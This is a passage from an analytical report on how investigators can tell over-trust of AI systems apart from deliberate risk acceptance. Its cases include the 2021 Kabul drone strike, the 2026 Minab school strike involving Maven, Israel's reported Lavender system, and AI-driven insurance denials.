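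One purpose of an assessment is to identify the causes of the harm, so staff could report that an analyst had trusted a system too much. But they are only required to record the date, place and type of operation, the weapon, the target, the units involved, the casualties and any lessons. They don't have to record what software recommended or whether anyone doubted it. Staff also don't need to examine imagery to conclude that civilians probably died. This makes it easier to acknowledge a death, but the resulting assessment may reveal little about what the operator saw.

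If credible information suggests that the harm resulted from a crime, staff must suspend the assessment and notify criminal investigators. Criminal investigators, rather than assessment staff, may therefore handle evidence that someone knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. Commands must also take care to omit findings about individuals' accountability when they share lessons from investigations. A finding that one officer knew about a system's errors might never reach the people who train the next crew.

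The Army conducts command investigations under Regulation 15-6, *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (Department of the Army, 2016). A commander appoints an investigating officer and sets the questions in a memorandum. Under the 2016 text, the officer should also address training, procedures, resources and leadership where relevant, which is broad enough to include what a crew had heard about a system's errors.

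However, the answer could embarrass the headquarters that ordered the investigation if that headquarters knew the error rate and did not pass it on. The regulation bars anyone who has a conflict of interest or is likely to be a witness from appointing the investigator, but this only works if somebody recognises the conflict beforehand. Witnesses also have less reason to be candid than they would with an accident board, because the Army can use the evidence in administrative action against them.

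The Army revised the regulation in June 2025. Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider 'credibility' in misconduct cases* reports that officials must now make a "credibility assessment" of a misconduct complaint before any fact-finding starts. This assessment screens complaints about personnel and, despite its name, is not the older test for reports of civilian deaths.

### The procedure in 2026

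Instruction 3000.17 is still formally in force, but much of what it relies on is missing. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives in its civilian-harm plan by the September 2025 deadline. The Army had proposed abolishing both the plan and the instruction, and by April 2026 the defence secretary had not announced a decision. A June memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new secondary name, still lists the instruction among its references. Staff cuts had begun before the 2026 strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran (see next section).

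The Department of Defense Inspector General found, among other gaps, that there is no standard list of questions for assessments. The plan had called for one, and such a list would be the obvious place to ask about AI. The Army was also supposed to lead work on minimum questions for investigations, but its officials said they had halted all activity on civilian harm. The department's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, maintained that the department was complying with the law and expected to finish reviewing the policy by the end of 2026.

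The assessors may soon be at risk of relying too much on AI themselves. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. If the assistant wrongly marks a report as unrelated to any US strike and a busy officer agrees, the mistake could end the inquiry.

### What a collateral damage estimate records

Military planners record one kind of risk acceptance before a strike. In collateral damage estimation, they estimate the harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings from the target, the weapon and the surroundings. They may then choose a smaller weapon or another time of day. If the expected number of civilian deaths is still above a set limit, a more senior commander decides whether to strike.

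An approved estimate of civilian harm records, at the time of the decision, what harm the commander expected and who decided to proceed. If the estimate was two civilian deaths and two civilians died, investigators have good evidence that the commander knowingly accepted that risk. If the estimate was zero, the commander may have accepted a general chance of error, but the estimate does not show that the commander accepted those deaths.

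Planners estimate collateral damage on the assumption that they have identified the target correctly. The Department of Defense lists collateral damage estimation separately from the criteria for positively identifying a target and from efforts to prevent misidentification. The estimate thus covers people near the target, and normally leaves out the chance that the people *at* the target are civilians too.

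Suppose planners believe that six fighters are in a house and estimate that a strike will kill an average of 0.5 civilians nearby. Suppose also that 10% of such identifications are wrong, that everyone in a wrongly identified house is a civilian, and that the strike kills all six people inside. If k is the expected number of deaths nearby, m the share of identifications that are wrong, and n the number of people inside, the expected number of civilian deaths is

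k + m × n = 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.1

The commander has approved the strike on an estimate of 0.5 civilian deaths, less than half the expected total. Over 100 such strikes, the estimates would include 50 civilian deaths and omit another 60. If a new AI system raised the share of wrong identifications to 20%, the omitted deaths would double to 120, but each estimate would still be 0.5.

When an AI system helps with identification, its errors increase the risk of misidentification, which the estimate leaves out. A commander who signed the estimate may have weighed only the danger to civilians from the blast and assumed that the identification was sound, so the signature alone doesn't show that the commander accepted the risk of misidentification. To show that, an investigator would need evidence that the commander knew how often identifications like this one were still wrong after any human checks.

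The identification criteria could supply some of that evidence. A commander who authorises strikes at a stated level of confidence has implicitly accepted that some will hit the wrong people. However, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not standardised the confidence levels required for positive identification. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had asked only for common terminology. Either way, investigators cannot tell from a phrase such as "high confidence", or from a score on an AI system's display, whether the commander had in mind one error in 10 or one in 100.

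### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In late August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

The team behind the strike had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla, and the team interpreted what he did that day as preparation for an attack. They thought he was loading explosives, but New York Times reporters later found that he had probably been loading containers of water for his family.

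The Pentagon asked the Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, to review the strike and the first military investigation of it. Said had not been involved in the operation. He examined how the team had identified the car, whether anyone should be held accountable, and what procedures needed to change. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved.

In November 2021 Said reported that errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, had led to the deaths. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Said concluded that the team had sincerely believed the car was a threat. No standard question had required this finding about state of mind, but it is evidence against the idea that the team fired knowing they might well have the wrong man. The team also had little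 time to check, because they feared another attack within hours.

The public findings do not attribute the mistake to an AI system. If software had picked out the Corolla, the way people explained away signs of innocence would have fitted the definition of automation bias. An investigator would then have to distinguish the team's trust in the software from its attachment to a theory it already held. One way would be to find out what the team believed before it saw the software's output, just as experimenters record a person's initial answer.

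The communication breakdowns matter because, as with the Patriot crews, a warning that did not reach the people making the decision is not evidence that they accepted the risk. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned that civilians were probably present, but only seconds before the missile hit.

Said also found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, which he considered easy to miss in real time. That is plausible, but he was judging with hindsight. A blinded re-read, like the one described for radiologists, would test this better if half the analysts received the original warning about a white Corolla.

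### Was an honest mistake a lawful one?

Said found no violation of law, including the law of war, and called the strike an honest mistake. Steven Kwon, the president of the aid group, asked how there could have been a mistake if nobody had acted wrongly. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation not to discipline anyone.

The law of war allows for mistakes, so ten civilian deaths do not prove a violation. But it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their target, and an honest belief alone does not satisfy that duty. Critics of the conclusion can cite Said's own findings, because if the team ignored innocent explanations and failed to share information, their belief may have been honest but unreasonable.

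Said answered that the team's conclusion had not been unreasonable given the information they had. Lawyers judge such decisions by what was known at the time, and small, understandable errors by several people can add up to a terrible one. Outsiders cannot properly test his answer because the full review is classified.

Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation, a practice known as red teaming. The Department of Defense Inspector General reports that the Army reopened a school for red teaming and ran its first course from August to October 2023, but has since stopped funding the instructors.

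### What a thousand assessments left out

The Kabul strike received far more scrutiny than most. In December 2021 the New York Times published an investigation by Azmat Khan based on 1,311 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The newspaper had obtained them through public-records requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. None of the files included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

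Khan also visited many of the strike sites, which military assessors had rarely done. In its files, the military gave misidentification as the cause of about 4% of the cases it had accepted as credible. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower.

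We would expect a gap in this direction if assessors used the same video and started from the same beliefs as the people who approved the strike. Someone who thought a man was a fighter before the strike will probably count him as one afterward. Collateral damage estimates also leave out the risk of misidentification, so the military was apparently weak at recording it both before and after a strike.

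The files sometimes revealed what people thought they were seeing. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces struck a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A military review concluded that the object was a child. This shows that the forces were mistaken about the object, but not how confident anyone was or whether a colleague had suggested another interpretation.

Poor record-keeping made such questions harder to answer. The Department of Defense Inspector General cites a May 2021 evaluation that found US Central Command's subordinate commands had applied its casualty procedures inconsistently. Without complete and timely paperwork, Central Command could not show that those commands had followed its policy.

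### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Airwars, a British non-profit founded in 2014, assesses civilian harm without access to military files. Its researchers collect local news, social media posts, photographs and victims' names, often in the original language, and try to locate each incident. They give a range for the number of deaths and grade each report by the quality of its sources and by whether the suspected military has accepted responsibility.

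Outside investigators can find deaths that a military has missed. Airwars estimated that the US-led coalition had probably killed at least 8,000 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while the coalition acknowledged about 1,400. Outsiders can also disprove an official account. A week before the Pentagon admitted its mistake, New York Times reporters identified Ahmadi and challenged the claim that he had been carrying a bomb. They relied partly on interviews and on security-camera footage from his workplace, which the strike team had not seen.

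Outside researchers cannot tell from the scene of a strike what the attackers decided. Suppose researchers prove that a missile destroyed a family's house. The attackers may have mistaken it for a military building, or aimed at a real target next door and missed. They may also have hit that target as planned, after a commander approved an estimate of civilian harm that included the family. The rubble and the death toll could be the same in each case. Researchers would need the intended coordinates, the estimate and the identification record to tell these cases apart. If an AI system was involved, they would also need its output and whatever the operator had been told about its errors.

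## What explains the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south-east of the country. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People familiar with the American investigation have told reporters that some military staff trusted an AI targeting system too much. Others have said that senior commanders ignored warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Both accounts may be right, because they can apply to different people.

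By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, so nearly everything known about the American decisions comes from leaks. Airwars (2026) reports that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

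### The death toll

Published death tolls range from 155 to 182, and the lower ones rest on better evidence. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. In a Reuters story that Al-Monitor (2026) carried the same month, Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175.

In April the county prosecutor lowered Iran's count of the dead to 156, after an investigation in which officials could identify many victims only by DNA. His figure included a fetus, which probably explains why the state broadcaster's breakdown comes to 155. Dhaka Tribune's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Airwars has since identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, and the UN mission gives the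 same two figures. None of these counts comes from the US government.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Just Security, drawing on New York Times reporting, says the school building was part of the base until some time between 2013 and 2016. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said that US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, took the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

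According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least one analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

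Neither over-trust nor risk acceptance describes this failure. The analyst was right about the site, but the commanders never received the note, so the note is not evidence that they knew about the school.

The later reviews are harder to explain. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would mean it was from about 2019. If that is right, the pictures were taken after the building had become separate from the base, so their age alone cannot explain the mistake. Someone may have mistaken the school in the imagery for a naval building because it was listed as one in the database.

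### What Maven added

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. The military's records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The same people said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

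These sources were well placed to know, but they gave Bloomberg a conclusion, and testing it would require knowing what the staff believed. The recommendation was wrong because a record was wrong, and staff could have trusted the record, the software, or both.

One plausible mistake is counting the same evidence twice. A person who sees a naval base in the database and then sees Maven recommend it as a target may think two sources agree, when Maven has only repeated the database. Suppose 2% of the entries in a target database are out of date, and software draws 1,000 recommendations from it without checking whether the entries are current. About 20 recommendations will be wrong, but someone who believes the software has removed nine in ten outdated entries will expect about two.

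That belief would be automation bias if staff had simply assumed it, but not if a trainer or a manual had told them so.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) gives some idea of what the staff should have known. His sources, who included former military officials, said that human reviewers would normally look over such a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. On this account, somebody had to request the comparison separately, so a recommendation from Maven did not mean that it had been done. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school.

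Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, not AI. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. That may well be how the error began, but automation bias is also a human error, so it could still have played a part later. Much of the account describes usual practice rather than this case, and it appeared in March, before the investigators had submitted a report.

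The sources also disagree about how much a language model contributed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents, and that language models were far from making targeting decisions. An investigator would have to settle this before deciding which output the staff had relied on.

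In October David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with that but does not establish what the person knew.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The evidence for risk acceptance comes from CNN, where Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes including the one on the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly flagged the intelligence for re-verification.

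If this is accurate, it is much stronger evidence of knowledge than a training record, because the warnings were about the data the commanders were about to use. "Expediency" also suggests a reason for going ahead, which someone who had overlooked the warnings would not have needed. But these are the sources' words, and the commanders may describe their reasons differently.

What the commanders knew also depends on how the warnings appeared. A commander who opened the entry for the school, read that its intelligence was years old and dismissed the alert accepted a risk with that target, but would not have known that the building was a school. If the commander had instead agreed to switch off all such alerts, they would have accepted a general risk, might never have seen the entry, and would not have known about the school either.

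The warnings may also have been so common that people stopped reading them, as happens with medication alerts in hospitals. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If most entries in the list of Iranian targets carried the same warning, it would have done little to show which ones were dangerous to strike.

Even so, the checking rule from earlier in the report suggests that the checks were worth making. As an invented example, suppose one flagged target in 1,000 is a civilian building with 100 people inside, and an hour's work catches 80% of such mistakes. Each check then saves 0.08 lives on average, or one life for every 12.5 hours of work. Twenty-five analysts could check all 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. A check on the school might have been quick, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

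In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators objected that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Commanders could still argue that delay has drawbacks too, such as losing the chance to surprise the enemy, but that argument would be stronger if the war had begun without notice.

The military also had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether anyone started the vetting. A recorded decision to skip vetting would support the CNN account. If the commanders believed the vetting had been done, they might have dismissed the warnings because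 they thought somebody had already dealt with them.

### The pace of the campaign and the missing staff

The pace of the first day, a thousand targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, is weak evidence that staff relied on Maven because they lacked time for a meaningful check. Reviews did not have to happen at the same rate as the strikes, and staff could have examined a fixed site such as the Minab base at any time in the preceding weeks. To judge whether time was short, investigators need to know how many people reviewed the list and for how long.

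Time pressure is a better explanation for targets chosen later. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. That could have left more time to check targets, or allowed commanders to ask for more of them.

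The US military also had fewer staff working to prevent civilian harm. Senator Hickenlooper's office says that civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands, which run operations in each region, were cut by more than 90%. According to Michigan Public (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

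The shortage of targeting specialists began earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the posts. But he saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

The staff cuts were deliberate, but they were a deliberate acceptance of this risk only if whoever ordered them knew that the specialists caught misidentified targets and that nobody else would do so reliably. Shortly after the war began, Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" for getting in the way of winning, but the remark doesn't show how many mistakes he expected without such rules.

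The claim that the specialists would have saved the school is also an inference. They would have needed to receive this target and look beyond the military's database. The school had a website, so a search outside the database would have had a good chance of finding it.

### How the accounts fit together

The explanations are compatible if different ones can apply to different people. In the table, "leaked" means anonymous sources described the investigation or the decisions to reporters.

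| People | What they reportedly knew or did | Explanation that would fit | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | Noticed that the site had changed | Neither; the note did not reach the target database | Leaked |
| Later reviewers of the site | Looked at it again without updating the database | Ordinary error or poor record-keeping | Leaked; their reasons are unknown |
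| Central Command staff using Maven | Put too much confidence in its recommendations | Over-trust, or false information about what it checks | Leaked; what they had been told is unknown |
| Senior commanders | Bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Risk acceptance | Leaked; which warnings they read is unknown |
| Officials who cut civilian-harm staff | Left fewer people to review targets | Risk acceptance, if they understood the effect | Cuts described by senators; effect on this strike inferred |

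The decisions may also have influenced one another. A commander might have dismissed the alerts because he thought Maven would catch an outdated target. He would then have known about the warning but still trusted the software too much. Staff below him might have seen that the alerts were gone and concluded that someone had verified the intelligence. In that case, the staff would have misplaced their trust because the commander had accepted the risk.

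This is why it matters whether the alerts disappeared before the staff saw the target. If they did, the staff had less reason to doubt the target. If the staff saw the alerts and sent the target up anyway, their trust in Maven looks less like an innocent mistake.

Anonymous sources may also favour the explanation that protects them or their colleagues. If warnings were ignored, responsibility falls on a few senior commanders, whereas if people trusted the software too much, it is shared among staff, trainers and a supplier. Neither account should be dismissed for this reason, but both are worth checking against records that do not depend on the sources.

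### Records that would settle it

In March people briefed on the inquiry said it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. To answer that, and to find out what each person knew, investigators would need:

- **The history of the alerts for this target.** It should identify who saw each warning, who dismissed it and when, and whether that person dismissed it alone or along with hundreds of others.
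- **Maven's output as the staff saw it.** A screen that displayed the age of the imagery would make ignorance harder to claim. A screen that displayed only a high ranking would make over-trust more likely.
- **What staff had been told Maven checks.** Training slides, manuals and messages from Palantir or from supervisors could show whether anyone had promised that the system would catch old intelligence.
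- **Requests for vetting or image comparison.** A refused request would be strong evidence that somebody knew a check was possible and chose to go without it.
- **The treatment of other targets with the same alert.** If commanders sent some back for verification and approved others, they were probably weighing the risk. If they approved every one, they may have decided to ignore the alerts altogether or stopped noticing them.
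- **The site's entry in the target database, with every change and review since 2019.** This would show what the later reviewers looked at and whether any of them could have seen the analyst's note.

Some of these records may not exist. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about a different strike, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. But in the Minab case, Bloomberg's sources knew that Maven had recommended the school, so somebody has a record or a memory of its output.

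### The delayed investigation

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the military's standard review of what a strike hit and achieved. Those stages indicated that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

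A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. But one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. The third stage could have shown what intelligence was available before the strike, and so whether a check would have revealed the school, though it would not have determined who was at fault.

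The general submitted an initial report in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an official said the investigation was still delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. President Donald Trump told Fox News he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

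On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October, and the Pentagon had announced no release date.

The investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from them.

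Central Command had tightened its targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automated search of public listings might well have found the school. But if staff trusted Maven because they thought it checked more than it did, they could make the same mistake with the new system unless somebody tells them what it checks and how often it misses an outdated target.

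## What if the institution accepted the error rate and the operator did not know it?

An organisation can accept a system's error rate long before an operator sees an error. If nobody tells the operator the rate, her approval is not evidence that she accepted that rate, but the organisation's records may show who did. These records should be most complete in system safety, a branch of engineering that requires a named official to sign for any remaining risk.

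### Signing for a hazard

The American military's procedure comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition dates from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability. Severity runs from 1 for a catastrophe, which includes any death, to 4 for negligible harm. Probability runs from A for "frequent" to E for "improbable", with F for a hazard that no longer exists. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a risk level. A hazard that could kill someone is a High risk if a death is likely at some point in the system's life, and a Serious risk if a death is unlikely but possible.

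The engineers then try to reduce the risk, ideally by designing the hazard out. Warning devices come late in the standard's order of preference, and procedures and training come last. For hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, so an instruction to the operator to check the output should not be the only safeguard.

Pentagon acquisition rules require someone to accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. A programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer must accept Serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive must accept High ones. A representative of the system's users must also agree to Serious and High risks.

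Suppose the Pentagon had bought the pharmacist's system for a military hospital. One release in 2,000 is wrong, she handles 200 releases a day for ten years, and one wrong release in 100 would kill a patient if she missed it. The risk level depends on how many of the wrong releases she catches.

| Share of wrong releases she catches | Expected deaths in ten years | Probability | Risk level | Who has to accept it |
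|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| 50% | 1.8 | Occasional | High | Acquisition executive |
| 0% | 3.7 | Probable | High | Acquisition executive |

If the engineers assume that the operator catches 95% of errors and she really catches half, the programme executive officer signs for a risk estimated at a tenth of its true size. The decision never reaches the acquisition executive, who should have made it.

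### What the signature proves

A signature of this kind is good evidence that a named person received a description of a hazard in a particular version of the system and decided to proceed. It also predates the accident, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. But the description may have been wrong, as in the pharmacy example.

The signature does not prove that the risk was worth taking either. The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the right authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so a risk can meet the definition even if that authority should not have accepted it.

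It also does not prove that the operator knew. The users' representative must be of equivalent rank to the official who accepts the risk, so the person who agrees on the operators' behalf is unlikely to be an operator. The standard says procedures and training should include appropriate warnings, but a warning that the system can make mistakes need not include the error rate.

A signature can also go out of date. If accident reports or user feedback show that the risk is higher than people thought, someone has to accept the revised risk. An investigator should therefore check for complaints dated after the signature.

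The procedure has a gap that matters for AI systems. According to slides from the U.S. Air Force (2015), it covers risks from the system itself, while operational commanders can accept operational risks without consulting the people who bought the system. Suppose a programme office accepts a targeting system's error rate because it expects analysts to spend an hour examining each output. A commander later cuts this to a minute because he thinks the programme office has dealt with the software's errors. Each has accepted a risk, but neither has accepted the risk of combining that error rate with a one-minute examination.

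### Lavender

The best-known claim that a military measured an AI system's error rate and then approved the system for wide use concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported for +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. According to an extract on iSideWith, the staff found Lavender 90% accurate at identifying an affiliation with Hamas, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. According to another extract, in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each recommendation. One source spent about "20 seconds" on each target before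 authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

The 10% error rate is the share of marked people in that sample whom staff judged to have no affiliation with Hamas. With several hundred people in the sample, the margin of sampling error is only about three percentage points. The definition of an error matters more, because a person can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. The share of marked people who were not lawful targets may therefore have been higher than 10%.

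The reported check could not have lowered that rate much. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 marks are wrong and ten of those 100 are women. Rejecting the ten women leaves 90 wrong marks in 990, or 9.1%. An officer who did this perfectly would still approve 90 of the 100 errors, because the check the army gave her could not identify men who had been wrongly marked.

The Israeli military disputes the account. It says the data is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The military also denies using AI to identify terrorists, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report. It told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. If that is true, Abraham's sources misdescribed the system. But an officer can over-trust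 even a database, as the outdated records behind the Minab strike suggest.

Later reporting has not settled the question. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary published about nine months into the war, argued that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but noted that nobody could fully verify the reported claims without access to the military's systems. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. That would be explicit acceptance of deaths near a target, but not of misidentifying the target, a risk that American collateral damage estimates also leave out.

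### Accepted at the top, or over-trusted below?

If Abraham's sources are right, "automation bias" poorly describes the error of an officer who approved a wrong target in 20 seconds. She followed a policy that someone had adopted after measuring the error rate. If she thought Lavender was right nine times in ten, she trusted it about as much as the sample justified. Whoever approved the policy decided to bomb people on that basis without a better check.

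The evidence does not fully support this reading, however, because the Longreads extract says the brief checks took place "despite knowing" about the 10% error rate without making clear who knew. If the officers knew, they accepted the risk too, though they may have had little authority to refuse it. If only their superiors knew, an officer may have believed Lavender was almost never wrong and so over-trusted it while working under a policy that accepted its errors.

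Her superiors may have made a similar mistake by trusting the reviewers too much. An official who approves a system with a 10% error rate may expect reviewers to catch most of the errors, as Uber's managers expected of their operator in Tempe. In that case, the official accepted a much smaller risk than the policy created.

Practice seems to have changed over time. Common Dreams quotes a source, identified as B., who said that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". He recalled that officers at first checked whether the machine had made an error, and later checked only that the target was a man. Commanders may have ordered that change, or officers may have gradually made it on their own.

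To decide between these readings, an investigator would need the sample, the approval, the name of whoever gave it, and whatever the officers were told about the error rate. None of this is public, and no one has published the full record of a single strike, with Lavender's output, the officer's review and the target's real identity. Outsiders therefore cannot say whether any particular death resulted from an error that someone had accepted.

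### Denials signed in batches

American health insurers are a better-documented comparison, although their decisions concern payment for care. In 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compares each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna considers acceptable for it. When they do not match, the system proposes a denial, and a company doctor signs it. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

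The former doctors knew they were not reviewing the claims, and two of them considered the system unfair to patients. Someone with only the log could not know this and might mistake the case for extreme automation bias. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX denials, and that requiring them to would be an "administrative hassle". Another former official said colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

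A 2014 presentation comes closer to a signed risk acceptance. Cigna was considering automatic denials for a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience" and could raise patients' costs, and Cigna went ahead. The officials knowingly accepted these effects on patients, but the published details include no estimate of how many denials would be wrong, so they don't show that the officials accepted an error rate.

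Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Patients have sued. The U.S. District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) set deadlines of 15 October 2026 for their motion to proceed as a class and 23 December for Cigna's opposition.

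### The 90% error rate in the UnitedHealth case

In a Minnesota lawsuit, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knew an AI model called nH Predict had a "90% error rate" and still used it to cut off elderly patients' rehabilitation care. The model compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how long the patient will need care.

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that patients or their families got reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure taken from a study of a different kind of insurance. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Nobody would have examined the other 9,980 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

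Better figures narrow the range only a little. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that patients appealed about 12% of the denials of advance approval that private Medicare insurers issued in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If these rates applied to nH Predict, between about 10% and 98% of its denials would have been wrong. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the 90% reversal rate cannot be used to estimate the error rate among unappealed denials. Still, a company that saw such a high reversal rate had good reason to check a random sample of them.

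UnitedHealth Group rejects the premise in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), where it says that it does not use nH Predict to deny care. Care coordinators use the model to plan discharges and help schedule reviews. They can approve care, but only physicians can deny it, and the company says physicians do so without relying on the model. On this account, a reversed denial is a physician's error, so it can't be used to estimate the model's error rate.

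The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth set a target for keeping patients' stays within 1% of the model's prediction, and disciplined employees who deviated from it. If that is true, an employee who followed a wrong prediction may have been relying on it under constraint, to protect her job, without trusting it or accepting its risk.

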